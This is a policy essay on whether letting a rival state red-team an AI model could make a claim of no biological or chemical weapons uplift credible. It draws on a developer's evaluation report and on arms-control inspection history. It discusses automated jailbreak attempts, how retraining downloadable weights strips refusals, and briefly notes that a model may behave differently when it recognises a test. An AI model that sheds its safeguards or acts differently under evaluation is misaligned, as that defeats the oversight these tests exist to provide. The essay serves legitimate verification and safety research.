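# Letting a rival state test an AI model to make a claim of no weapons uplift credible

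## What a no-uplift claim says and why outsiders doubt it

Large AI language models can answer questions about virology and toxic chemistry, and governments worry that some of those answers could help people make weapons. Uplift is what a model adds to a person's or group's ability to make or use a weapon. A no-uplift claim is a statement by a developer or state that a model provides no significant uplift. Outsiders doubt such claims because they make it easier for the claimant to release the model and avoid foreign complaints, and because outsiders usually have little means of checking them. One possible remedy is to let a rival state try to disprove the claim, since it has the strongest motive to do so.

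### The weapons determination for Beam

In November 2026 the American company Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model, so anybody can download the model's parameters and run or alter it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the risk from Beam as "Limited" for both biological and chemical weapons. Reflection uses "Limited" to mean no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders, and no material growth in threats "relative to comparable open-weight models". The rating therefore depends heavily on what Beam is compared with. For biology, the company compared it with twelve other open models, eight of them Chinese, but not with a world without AI.

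The comparison matters because Beam's raw scores on biology are high. On four sets of written questions it beat the figures that Reflection gives for human experts:

| Question set | Beam | Expert figure | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Virology laboratory methods | 52% | 21.1% | tied 3rd |
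| Work with human pathogens | 61% | 31% | 1st |

Reflection also ran a small trial in which twenty participants without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used the Chinese model Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work. An expert graded the plans against 14 weighted indicators. Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. The average score was 0.4 for the Beam group and 6.6 for the Kimi group, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's points. Reflection states that the study is not statistically significant, and concludes from it that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

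The trial can't support that sentence because no group worked without AI, so nobody measured the difference that the word "uplift" refers to. A participant who scored zero with a model's help gained nothing that the grading could register. The score of 56 may be due to the model or to an unusually able participant, and there is no way to tell which without an AI-free group.

The chemical evidence is thinner. Beam scored 62.4% on 408 multiple-choice questions, where guessing would earn 25%, and there was no human trial. For both kinds of weapon, Reflection also commissioned the security firm Gray Swan, whose automated attacker made up to 200 attempts per scenario to get Beam to give operational help. Attempts rarely succeeded, and in more than half of the scenarios none did. (Reflection reports 50 scenarios for each kind of weapon, but its breakdown by subject adds up to 150 for each.) Human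 testers from two outside companies, Handshake and Mercor, also spent 1,500 hours testing Beam across thirteen kinds of harm.

A sceptical foreign government could check more of this than usual, because it can download Beam, rerun tests and train the model further. But it cannot check the trial. It has no access to the participants or their sessions, the participants used a pre-launch version, and Reflection left several key indicators out of the grading scheme so that the scheme would not become a hazard. Models that stay on their developer's servers are harder to check. A foreign government can at most probe the public product, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists what that misses, starting with any large deployment that is not public.

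### A model that cannot help and a model that declines to

A model may score low for harmful help because it lacks the ability or because safeguards keep it from using the ability it has. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate programs, called filters, that screen what users type and what the model writes.

Beam's safety appears to depend more on safeguards than on missing knowledge, at least in biology. It ranked first of the 13 models on the pathogen questions, so it has the background knowledge. It refused 64.6% of 398 high-risk biology requests that it should have turned down. That was the second-best result in the comparison, but roughly a third of the requests still got a substantive response. Reflection lists personal data and sexual content among the material it removed from the training text, and it leaves detection tailored to individual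 harms to future work.

The difference is crucial to a rival state because safeguards can be removed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in its guidance on outside assessments that behavioural training often makes only shallow changes and leaves harmful capabilities accessible. Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. The host state (the one whose developer built the model) may not need to, since it can press the developer for a version without safeguards. A high refusal rate will therefore do little to reassure a rival that worries about the host's own weapons programme. Reflection describes no test of a Beam version retrained to drop its refusals, although a competent weapons-maker would presumably use such a version of a downloadable model.

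Getting a model to perform at its best, which evaluators call elicitation, is a skill in itself. It includes clever prompting, giving the model tools such as search or a programming environment, and training it further. Scores can vary greatly with how much effort evaluators put in. In one of Reflection's tests, models had to disguise hazardous DNA sequences from screening software. Beam averaged 27.9%, but the same model scored 51.6% when only the best of three attempts counted. Reflection also concedes that better software around the model could materially raise scores on its computer-intrusion tests.

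### Why a failed search is weak evidence

No-uplift claims are hard to trust mainly because testers who find no uplift may only have looked badly. If testers do find uplift, one working demonstration that others can repeat can settle the matter.

A little arithmetic makes the gap visible. Suppose an outsider thinks at the start that there is a 30% chance that a model provides uplift. Let *d* be the probability that the testers would find the uplift if it were there, and assume they never raise a false alarm. After a positive finding the outsider's estimate goes to 100%, whatever *d* was. After a negative finding it becomes

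0.3 × (1 − *d*) / (0.3 × (1 − *d*) + 0.7)

With a thorough search (*d* = 0.9) the estimate drops to about 4%. With a middling one (*d* = 0.5) it drops to 18%. With a feeble one (*d* = 0.1) it is still 28%, and the outsider has learned almost nothing. (Real demonstrations do raise false alarms. A plan can look convincing and fail in the laboratory, or contain nothing beyond a textbook. But outsiders can examine a demonstration, which they can't do with a search that came up empty.)

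Small samples add to the doubt. In Reflection's trial, no Beam user scored close to the 56 that one Kimi user reached. But even if 26% of novices could reach that score with Beam, a sample of ten would include none of them about one time in twenty. The trial therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% standard, that a quarter of novices could score that high.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a common flaw in safety reasoning is treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. It adds that even expert teams can miss new methods of attack, and that the most dangerous ones may surface only after release, when many different adversaries start probing the model.

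The result of the formula depends on *d*, and with in-house or commissioned tests the host largely determines *d* by choosing the testers, the tools and when the search stops. The host also has a motive to keep the search weak, because it would like to release the model or avoid foreign pressure over it, and a strong search can only make that harder. A developer that keeps testing when results look bad and stops when they look good will produce reassuring reports that it sincerely believes. Nothing suggests that Reflection held back, and it is fairly candid about the limits of its tests, but a host that did hold back could publish much the same document.

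Analysts in both countries describe the resulting stand-off. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that if Chinese officials say they are testing for some danger, their American counterparts cannot just take their word for it. Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, says in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that China sees evaluations built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while a safety pledge without outside verification does little to reassure Washington. Dong wants the checking of AI to be as adversarial as arms control, whose designers assumed that states might cheat. He adds that a model, unlike a missile, may behave differently when it recognises a test.

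### The device in outline

A negative finding is weak because outsiders can't be sure how hard anyone searched. One answer is to give the search to someone who badly wants to find uplift. The host names one specific model, the declared model, and states that it provides no significant weapons uplift. It then invites a rival red team, a group of testers sent or chosen by a competing state whose government would gain from finding uplift. For an agreed period, the testers try everything the rules allow to get weapons help from the declared model. They then report either a positive finding, with the evidence for it, or a negative finding, with an account of what they tried. If testers with that motive and real access find nothing, third countries have a better reason to believe the host than its own tests could give them.

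The device has four working parts:

1. Acceptance. The host agrees to the test, and its willingness may itself be informative if a host with something to hide would have refused.
2. Access. The testers need enough time, tools and control over the model for a serious search, including, perhaps, a version without safeguards.
3. The report. Rivals have a motive to exaggerate, so outsiders need some way to judge what the testers claim.
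4. Containment of leaks. The testers may learn things that help their own side. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises the possibility that verification uncovers properties of a model that nobody knew about, and so strengthens the rival.

The idea draws on three fields that are rarely combined. Arms control has long experience with hostile inspectors; the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets one member demand a short-notice inspection of another. Signalling theory, a branch of economics and game theory, explains when an act is believable because a dishonest party would lose more by it than an honest one. Model evaluation provides the methods for testing the model for weapons uplift.

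### Proposals and acceptances so far

No published text appears to propose the full arrangement, in which a rival state tests a model to make a no-uplift claim credible, though several come close to parts of it. The closest may be an article that Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wrote for China Daily in November 2025. Castro suggests joint red-team exercises, in which researchers probe advanced models for misuse potential under academic or multilateral frameworks with strict protection of intellectual property. ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) likens the proposal to American and Soviet collaboration on nuclear safety. This differs from one government sending a team to prove another wrong, because the researchers would be working together to prevent accidents.

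Two other proposals would have the rivals only discuss testing. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority* suggests that the two countries exchange information on how best to red-team models for biological and chemical weapons risks. Sheehan also favours sharing approaches to testing, and thinks binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably out of reach for now. Dong goes further and calls for replicable third-party tests under continuous, jointly designed verification, but does not assign the testing to the rival.

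Research on verifying AI treaties has often addressed questions other than whether a model gives weapons uplift. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets out ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres, from satellite images to chips that report their own location. The inspections of AI developers it describes consist of interviews, document audits and possibly code reviews, all of which an inspector could complete without asking the model for help with a weapon.

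No state appears to have accepted such a test either. The nearest official process is the new one between the United States and China. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents at their Washington summit in September 2026. They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Ahead of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Even if they share methods, each side would still be testing its own models.

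Companies have come closer than states to letting a rival test their models. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Both firms, however, are subject to the same government. How much the US and China should attempt in their dialogue is itself disputed. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against running it like an arms-control negotiation, and says that even agreed red lines on biosecurity and model theft are more than the next phase of talks can deliver.

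## How challenge inspections work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and where an AI test differs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and has 193 member states. Its inspectors mostly make routine visits to sites that members have declared. A member that suspects another of a breach can request a challenge inspection, in which inspectors go at short notice to whatever place the accuser names. The treaty's detailed rules for these inspections were written for a state that may well be cheating, so they are a natural starting point for designing tests of a rival's AI model. No state is known to have used the procedure, which is its big weakness as a precedent.

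### From the request to the report

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the principles for challenge inspections in *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and the timetable in an annex, *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The accusing state sends its request to the 41-member Executive Council and to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty. The state must identify the site, the suspected breach and the information behind its suspicion, but it need not prove anything. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises a workshop of 28 experts from eight countries, who noted that the treaty requires only a "concern" and that the accuser can keep its sources secret.

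The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it may do if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three quarters of all members, or 31 of the 41, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting for the inspection. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and the accused state therefore has no veto. If both states sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them abstain or stay away. Trapp, a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators, points out in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that the Council's other decisions of substance need only two thirds.

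The treaty sets a time limit for nearly every step. "Arrival" in the table means the team's arrival at the country's point of entry, usually an international airport.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Council votes to block | 12 hours after it receives the request |
| The inspected state learns the location | At least 12 hours before planned arrival |
| The inspected state starts logging vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival |
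| The inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival |
| The team reaches the site | 36 hours after arrival |
| Talks about the perimeter end | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
| The team gets inside | 108 hours after arrival |
| The inspection ends | 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more |
| The team submits a preliminary report | 72 hours after its return |
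| The inspected state sees a draft of the final report | 20 days after the inspection |
| The team submits the final report | 30 days after the inspection |

A state that uses every permitted delay can have five days (12 hours of notice plus 108 more) between learning the location and letting inspectors in. At most declared sites it has much less time, because the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and enter after a briefing of no more than three hours.

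Most of the delay comes from the perimeter, the line around the area that the inspectors may search. If the two sides can't agree on it, the inspected state's version stands. Part X requires that version to contain the whole requested area, so Syria could not have proposed the much narrower line that Greengarden (2020) expects in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. A cheating state would do better to draw the line too wide because, as Tucker explains, that creates more places to hide things and makes them harder for inspectors to find.

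Evidence can also leave the site. According to Tucker, the OPCW considered the inspected state's vehicle log "utterly lacking in credibility". Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they watch the exits themselves and may check departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars.

Inside the site, the inspected state can still protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, under what the treaty calls managed access. The state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or have the inspectors choose a few buildings rather than visit them all. It may also limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. It must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it withholds is unrelated to the accusation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. British officials who ran practice inspections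 at their own government's sites told Tucker's workshop that no building is too sensitive for some form of access. They had also noticed that inspectors became suspicious when a site seemed too helpful.

The final report contains the inspection team's factual findings and a separate assessment of how much access and cooperation the team got. Both states may comment. The Executive Council then considers whether a breach occurred and whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection. If there was abuse, the Council may consider making that state pay part of the cost.

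### Who inspects

The Director-General picks the team from the OPCW's own inspectors. Part X bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state, so an accusing rival's own experts cannot join. The accusing state may send only an observer, who can be its own national or a third country's. The inspected state should normally accept the observer but may refuse, in which case the final report must record the refusal.

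The accusing state's observer sees only what the inspected state allows, but may contact the accuser's embassy throughout and make recommendations, which the inspection team may ignore. The team must keep the observer informed of what it finds. Tucker's experts thought an observer would make the result more credible, because the accusing side could confirm for itself that the team had done its job properly. They also saw a risk, because an observer does not share the inspectors' duty to protect confidential data. In one British practice inspection, the organisers gave the person playing the observer a list of intelligence to collect. The inspected side confined him to a small room, and he called a press conference to accuse it of concealment.

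A rival red team would be this kind of observer, but it would run the whole inspection. Article IX of the treaty also lets any two members arrange inspections between themselves by mutual consent. Legally, that clause is closer to an invited AI test than the challenge procedure is, and states have inspected each other without an international body under other agreements.

### Why nobody has asked for one

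No member requested a challenge inspection from 1997 to July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). There appears to have been no request in 2026 either, although some members were suspected of violations. In March 2026, the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* accused Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals" and pressed Sudan to publish the findings of its own investigation. Two visits in Syria that year had the government's consent. In January, OPCW staff visited a military base that held undeclared items, after the government had supplied the information they needed to travel safely (OPCW, 2026). In May, a team backed by the Syrian authorities found dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons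 found in Syria* (2026).

The best-known missed opportunity for a challenge inspection is Iran. In 2000 the United States publicly alleged that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of agent. Iran denied such accusations, and the United States never asked for an inspection. Greengarden cites Tucker's explanation that the Americans may not have wanted to expose their intelligence. That is plausible even though the treaty lets an accuser keep its sources secret. Inspectors need fairly precise information to search a large site, and Tucker's experts expected anything told to the Council to leak.

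Accusers may also fear a retaliatory inspection request. Greengarden suggests that several states could make the accusation together, and he expects the Council to throw out a baseless counter-request. That expectation seems too optimistic, because blocking any request, honest or spiteful, requires 31 members to vote against it within 12 hours.

Another deterrent to requesting a challenge inspection is that the inspectors may find nothing. Greengarden quotes the legal scholar Masahiko Asada, who warned that an inspection might "declare the 'innocence'" of a state that others still doubt. Something like this happened at Barzah, a Syrian research centre that OPCW teams inspected twice in 2017 on the Council's orders. They found no listed chemicals and saw no forbidden activity. In April 2018 the United States, France and Britain still bombed the centre, which they considered part of Syria's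 chemical weapons programme. These were not challenge inspections, and the first was a weak search because Syria had more than five weeks' notice and the team did not inspect every area. But three governments trusted their own intelligence over a neutral team's negative finding, which is some reason to let doubting states do the searching themselves.

Members also disagree about whether a state must consult the state it accuses before requesting an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that it must exhaust all consultations first. The European Union points out that the negotiators changed "shall" to "should, whenever possible" in the relevant sentence. Consulting first would be courteous, but it would also warn a guilty state that an inspection might follow.

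Disuse of challenge inspections has probably made these problems worse. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that the longer states wait, the more attention and expectation the first inspection will attract. According to Trapp, states avoided challenge inspections in Syria partly because they feared that a failed one would damage the procedure. They relied instead on missions agreed with the Syrian government. Because the terms of these missions depended on what Syria and later Russia would support, the missions were easy to accuse of bias.

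Practical obstacles would hamper a first challenge inspection, though they can hardly explain why there has been none in decades. According to the OPCW, 51 members had not yet designated a point of entry in May 2025. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that by November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid US contributions.

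These explanations come mostly from analysts, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The fear of a clean result is the most difficult one for an AI test, because a clean result is what the host wants. A rival that expects to find nothing may prefer to decline the test and keep voicing its doubts.

### Where an AI test differs

A challenge inspection can reach any site on a member's territory, whereas an AI test covers only the model that the host has declared. This matters because a declaration can be incomplete, as Syria's was. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and an international mission eliminated its declared stockpile within about a year, but inspectors were still finding undeclared munitions in 2026. A host could likewise submit a harmless model and keep a stronger one for its weapons scientists. The testers would correctly report that the declared model provides no weapons uplift.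 That finding could reassure a rival worried about the model's public release, but not one worried about the host's own weapons programme.

The testers also need to know that they have the right model. Chemical inspectors may use location-finding equipment to confirm that their hosts have taken them to the right place. AI testers could compute a cryptographic hash of the model's file, a short code that changes if the file changes. Matching hashes would show that two files are the same, but not that the developer's public service runs that file.

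Surprise matters less in an AI test than in a chemical weapons inspection. Nerve agent that a factory manager removes before the inspectors come still exists somewhere else. But if a developer removes dangerous knowledge from a model before a test and then releases that same version, the public gets a safer model. The preparation is deceptive only if the developer keeps or deploys the old version.

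The largest difference is in what counts as a finding. Trapp gives three conditions for technical evidence of a treaty breach: it must bear directly on the legal question, come from accepted methods with known margins of error, and be judged by accepted criteria. Sarin, a nerve agent with no use outside warfare, comes close to meeting all three. The OPCW sends samples to laboratories that regularly pass its proficiency tests, and it tracks who has handled each sample. Evidence of uplift does badly on every condition:

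- A correct answer about virology does not show that the person who asked could make a weapon.
- Nobody knows the margin of error between a test score and real help in a laboratory.
- States have not agreed on how much help is "significant", or compared with what. If a host used other open models as its yardstick, as Reflection did, and a rival insisted on people without AI, the two sides could accept the same data and reach opposite conclusions.

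As Bertha explains, the treaty defines chemical weapons by their purpose, so a chemical can count as a weapon even if it isn't on the treaty's lists. Chlorine, for example, is common in the pharmaceutical industry but was also the main agent in the Syrian attacks, so an inspector who finds it has to judge what it is for. Most findings about an AI model's uplift would require a similar judgment, and very few would be as clear as finding sarin.

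Unlike a chemical plant, a model is a file that can be copied. Watching a site's exits would achieve little, because a developer can hide a copy without moving anything through them. Testers who obtain the file could also take the model home. But copying lets a developer preserve the exact version that was tested, so a second team can repeat the work months later, whereas a plant changes after inspectors leave.

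An AI test need not be as short as a challenge inspection, because a preserved copy of the model could remain available for longer without interrupting the developer's business, although the computing would cost money. Tucker's experts expected each inspector to spend eight hours in every 24 on active inspection, or 28 hours in an 84-hour visit. The outside testers of Beam spent 1,500 hours on it, so matching them in one such visit would take about 54 inspectors.

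Finally, an AI test has no equivalent of the Executive Council. Under the chemical treaty, neutral inspectors gather the facts and report them to the Council, a political body of many states, which judges compliance. A rival's red team would gather facts for its own government, which already has a view on whether the claim is true.

### What an AI test could borrow

The most useful rule may be the duty to demonstrate compliance. Under Article IX, an accused state must help the inspectors, and if it limits their access, it must try to settle the same doubt in another way. An AI host could accept a similar duty. For example, if it refused to hand over a version of the model without safeguards, its own staff could run the testers' prompts on that version while the testers watched.

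Managed access would work only partly for an AI test. The host could hide its training data and computer code, just as a factory covers unrelated machines, and still let the testers choose which subjects to probe. But while a factory can usually hide its secrets without hiding what the inspectors came to check, the host of an AI test may be unable to, because the answers that would reveal weapons uplift may also reveal how capable the model is in biology or chemistry generally.

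The practice of recording refusals would carry over to an AI test almost unchanged. Both sides could keep a log of every request for access, what the host granted, and what it offered in place of anything it refused. Outsiders could then judge how thorough the search had been. By contrast, the OPCW's report on the first inspection at Barzah disclosed that the team had not inspected every area, but according to Greengarden, it did not explain why.

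## What happened when rival states inspected each other

Arms-control treaties between two states nearly always leave inspection to the rivals themselves. The Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, has data on 99 verification mechanisms, or arrangements for checking compliance, in agreements from 1959 to 2015. An agreement can contain several mechanisms. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, sorted them by who inspects. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 use party-on-party inspection, in which each state's own staff inspect the other without an international body. In agreements among more than two states, 20 mechanisms use party-on-party inspection and 18 are run by an international body.

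International bodies run only 21 of the 99 mechanisms, but they carry out nine of the 13 challenge verifications, which let one state contest another's compliance. A rival red team would use a rival's own inspectors to test a disputed claim, which treaties have usually avoided.

These counts can't show that the combination fails, because they cover what agreements provide for, not whether an inspection settled a dispute. The chemical treaty's challenge procedure belongs in such a list even though nobody has used it. Thirteen is also a small number, and several mechanisms may come from one treaty. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) gives a practical explanation for the high bilateral figure in the same data, which is that two states can manage mutual inspection by themselves, while hundreds of such pairings would be hard to coordinate.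 The paper adds that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

According to Chennery and colleagues, when parties inspect each other, their inspectors tend to get deep access to particular items, while international inspectors get broader access to whole areas. That pattern suits testing one declared AI model, which is an item inspection, but not searching a country for undeclared models. How well rivals' inspections have worked has to be judged case by case, and four cases had very different results.

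### Resident inspectors at missile plants

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, 24 Americans began work at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, on 2 July 1988, and a Soviet team arrived the same day at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The inspectors could watch the gates around the clock and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant.

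The American inspectors had to check whether missiles leaving Votkinsk were SS-20s, which the treaty banned, or SS-25s, which it allowed. The plant had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars, but their second stages differed in length, at 2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25. To tell them apart, the inspectors could weigh, measure and scan any departing railcar big enough to hold an SS-20. Eight times a year they could also pick a missile and look inside its open canister. Soviet negotiators had proposed letting the Americans use approved sensors and imaging devices.

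The plant at Magna had made motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987, and the United States offered it for inspection in reciprocity. Soviet inspectors there could stop, measure and weigh large vehicles.

Neither side relied on goodwill. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one American at Votkinsk said of the early work, "Everything is suspect." An American nurse said 30 people lived on about two and a half acres and had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave, which they often did not get.

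The one major dispute was over CargoScan, the X-ray machine for scanning railcars. It was behind schedule, and according to The Moscow Times (2015), opponents of the treaty such as Senator Jesse Helms used the delay to argue that nobody could verify peace. In early 1990 Soviet officials raised concerns about X-ray safety, operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets would not agree to a scan. The Americans kept the car under watch in their compound until 9 March, when Soviet officials announced they were taking it away. Two more cars left unscanned that day.

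Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the machine was working under revised procedures by the end of March. The dispute stayed manageable partly because the inspectors had another way to check. Before the first railcar left, the American commander asked to see inside the canister, as the treaty allowed, and the Soviets opened it. The other two cars got only a manual inspection, which left some doubt about them but not about the whole treaty.

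American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory could not tell whether another factory was making SS-20s. According to a count by the Federation of American Scientists, American teams also made 452 visits of other kinds under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and the United States hosted 270 foreign teams. The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles in all.

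### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Throughout the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The accusation came largely from a calibration error, as van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification*. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, using a formula based on explosions in Nevada and the Sahara. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens the waves. Kazakhstan, where the Soviets tested, has no such rock, so explosions there looked bigger than they were. The Americans had known of the problem since 1965, when the formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska. In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted that the formula needed a correction,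 but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested.

Some officials then treated uncertainty as evidence of guilt. In June 1988 the director of the US arms-control agency testified that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. Van der Vink and Paine point out that he gave this as his reason for calling Soviet violations likely.

Better measurement could have reduced the uncertainty. Analysts described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of 2, meaning that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If they combine *Z* independent methods, each accurate to within a factor *K*, the result is accurate to within a factor of

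*K*^(1/√*Z*)

Combining two methods that each have an uncertainty factor of 2 reduces the factor to about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. Seismic stations inside the Soviet Union would have made such combinations practical.

President Reagan preferred an on-site method of estimating yield called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and they estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. To compare methods, the two governments agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would explode one bomb while the other's scientists measured it on site with their own equipment. The American test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

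Both hosts gave up a good deal of secrecy. The Soviets let American military transports fly in and an American crew drill the measuring hole with its own rig, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The hosts apparently also worried about what visiting instruments might pick up, judging by an American file list in the National Archives that includes a "Preliminary Evaluation of Anti-Intrusion Device" among papers given to the Soviets.

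CORRTEX measured the American test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was awkward for the Americans because it was over the legal limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations gave 140, the planned yield. The Soviet news agency TASS noted the irony but reported that the United States had kept to the treaty, and neither government alleged a breach. The two readings were compatible, since the Reagan administration had put the accuracy of CORRTEX at a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 155 could mean a true yield of about 120 to 200 kilotons. The treaty also excused one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. For the Soviet test, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, got 113 kilotons from seismic data.

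In February 1990 the US government's annual report on Soviet compliance dropped the charge of "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. The Senate approved ratification that September. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist, recalls that the two teams came to trust each other and that all their later cooperation depended on that trust.

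Van der Vink and Paine argue that American officials promoted CORRTEX partly to delay a complete ban on testing, since it works only on explosions that the host announces in advance. If they are right, the experiment ended a dispute that better use of seismic data could have ended years earlier. It still let each side's scientists compare their methods on the same explosion, which gave both governments a shared way to interpret the evidence. Rival AI testers could do the same by first trying their methods on a model whose abilities both sides already know.

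### Visits to biological sites

In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain and described a secret biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such programmes but has no inspectors. Under American and British pressure, President Mikhail Gorbachev invited the two countries to visit sites belonging to Biopreparat, the nominally civilian agency Pasechnik had worked for. The Soviet government soon asked for visits in return.

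| Date | Visitors | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Biopreparat institutes in Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Fort Detrick, Dugway, Pine Bluff and the Salk Institute's vaccine site at Swiftwater |
| October 1993 | American and British | Pokrov and Berdsk |
| January 1994 | American and British | Omutninsk and Obolensk |
| February 1994 | Russian | Two Pfizer sites and the Plum Island animal disease centre |
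| March 1994 | Russian | Evans Medical, Liverpool |

David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in every round of visits, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). Long negotiations before the first visits gave the Soviets time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers. At Koltsovo, technicians admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said their enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

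The Soviet team that toured the United States in December 1991 included Biopreparat's first deputy chief, Kanatjan Alibekov. He defected the next year and took the name Ken Alibek. In *Biohazard*, Alibek and Handelman (1999) write that Biopreparat's head, General Kalinin, told a team member, Grigory Shcherbakov, to "come back with evidence that the Americans are making weapons". Alibek learned of this from Shcherbakov and did not hear Kalinin say it.

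At Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological research base in Maryland, the hosts gave the team a map and let it choose buildings. The visitors insisted on seeing one where the Americans said there was nothing. They found a pile of greyish powder, which a colonel tasted and which was road salt. Another officer climbed onto a laboratory bench and began pulling tiles from the ceiling. At Dugway, a proving ground in Utah, Alibek saw rusty doors and no test animals. At Pine Bluff, a former weapons plant in Arkansas, he found tanks in a dusty building and a notebook from 1973, and a third officer stopped the bus to climb a water tower. By then Alibek had concluded that the Americans no longer worked on biological weapons, but the military members of the team disagreed.

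According to Alibek, the team's ten-page report described nothing that amounted to a weapons programme. He says Kalinin and Shcherbakov attached a "summary" claiming that the visit had proved one existed, and sent both to the Kremlin. An army directorate added a recommendation that Russia continue its own offensive research, and Alibek resigned.

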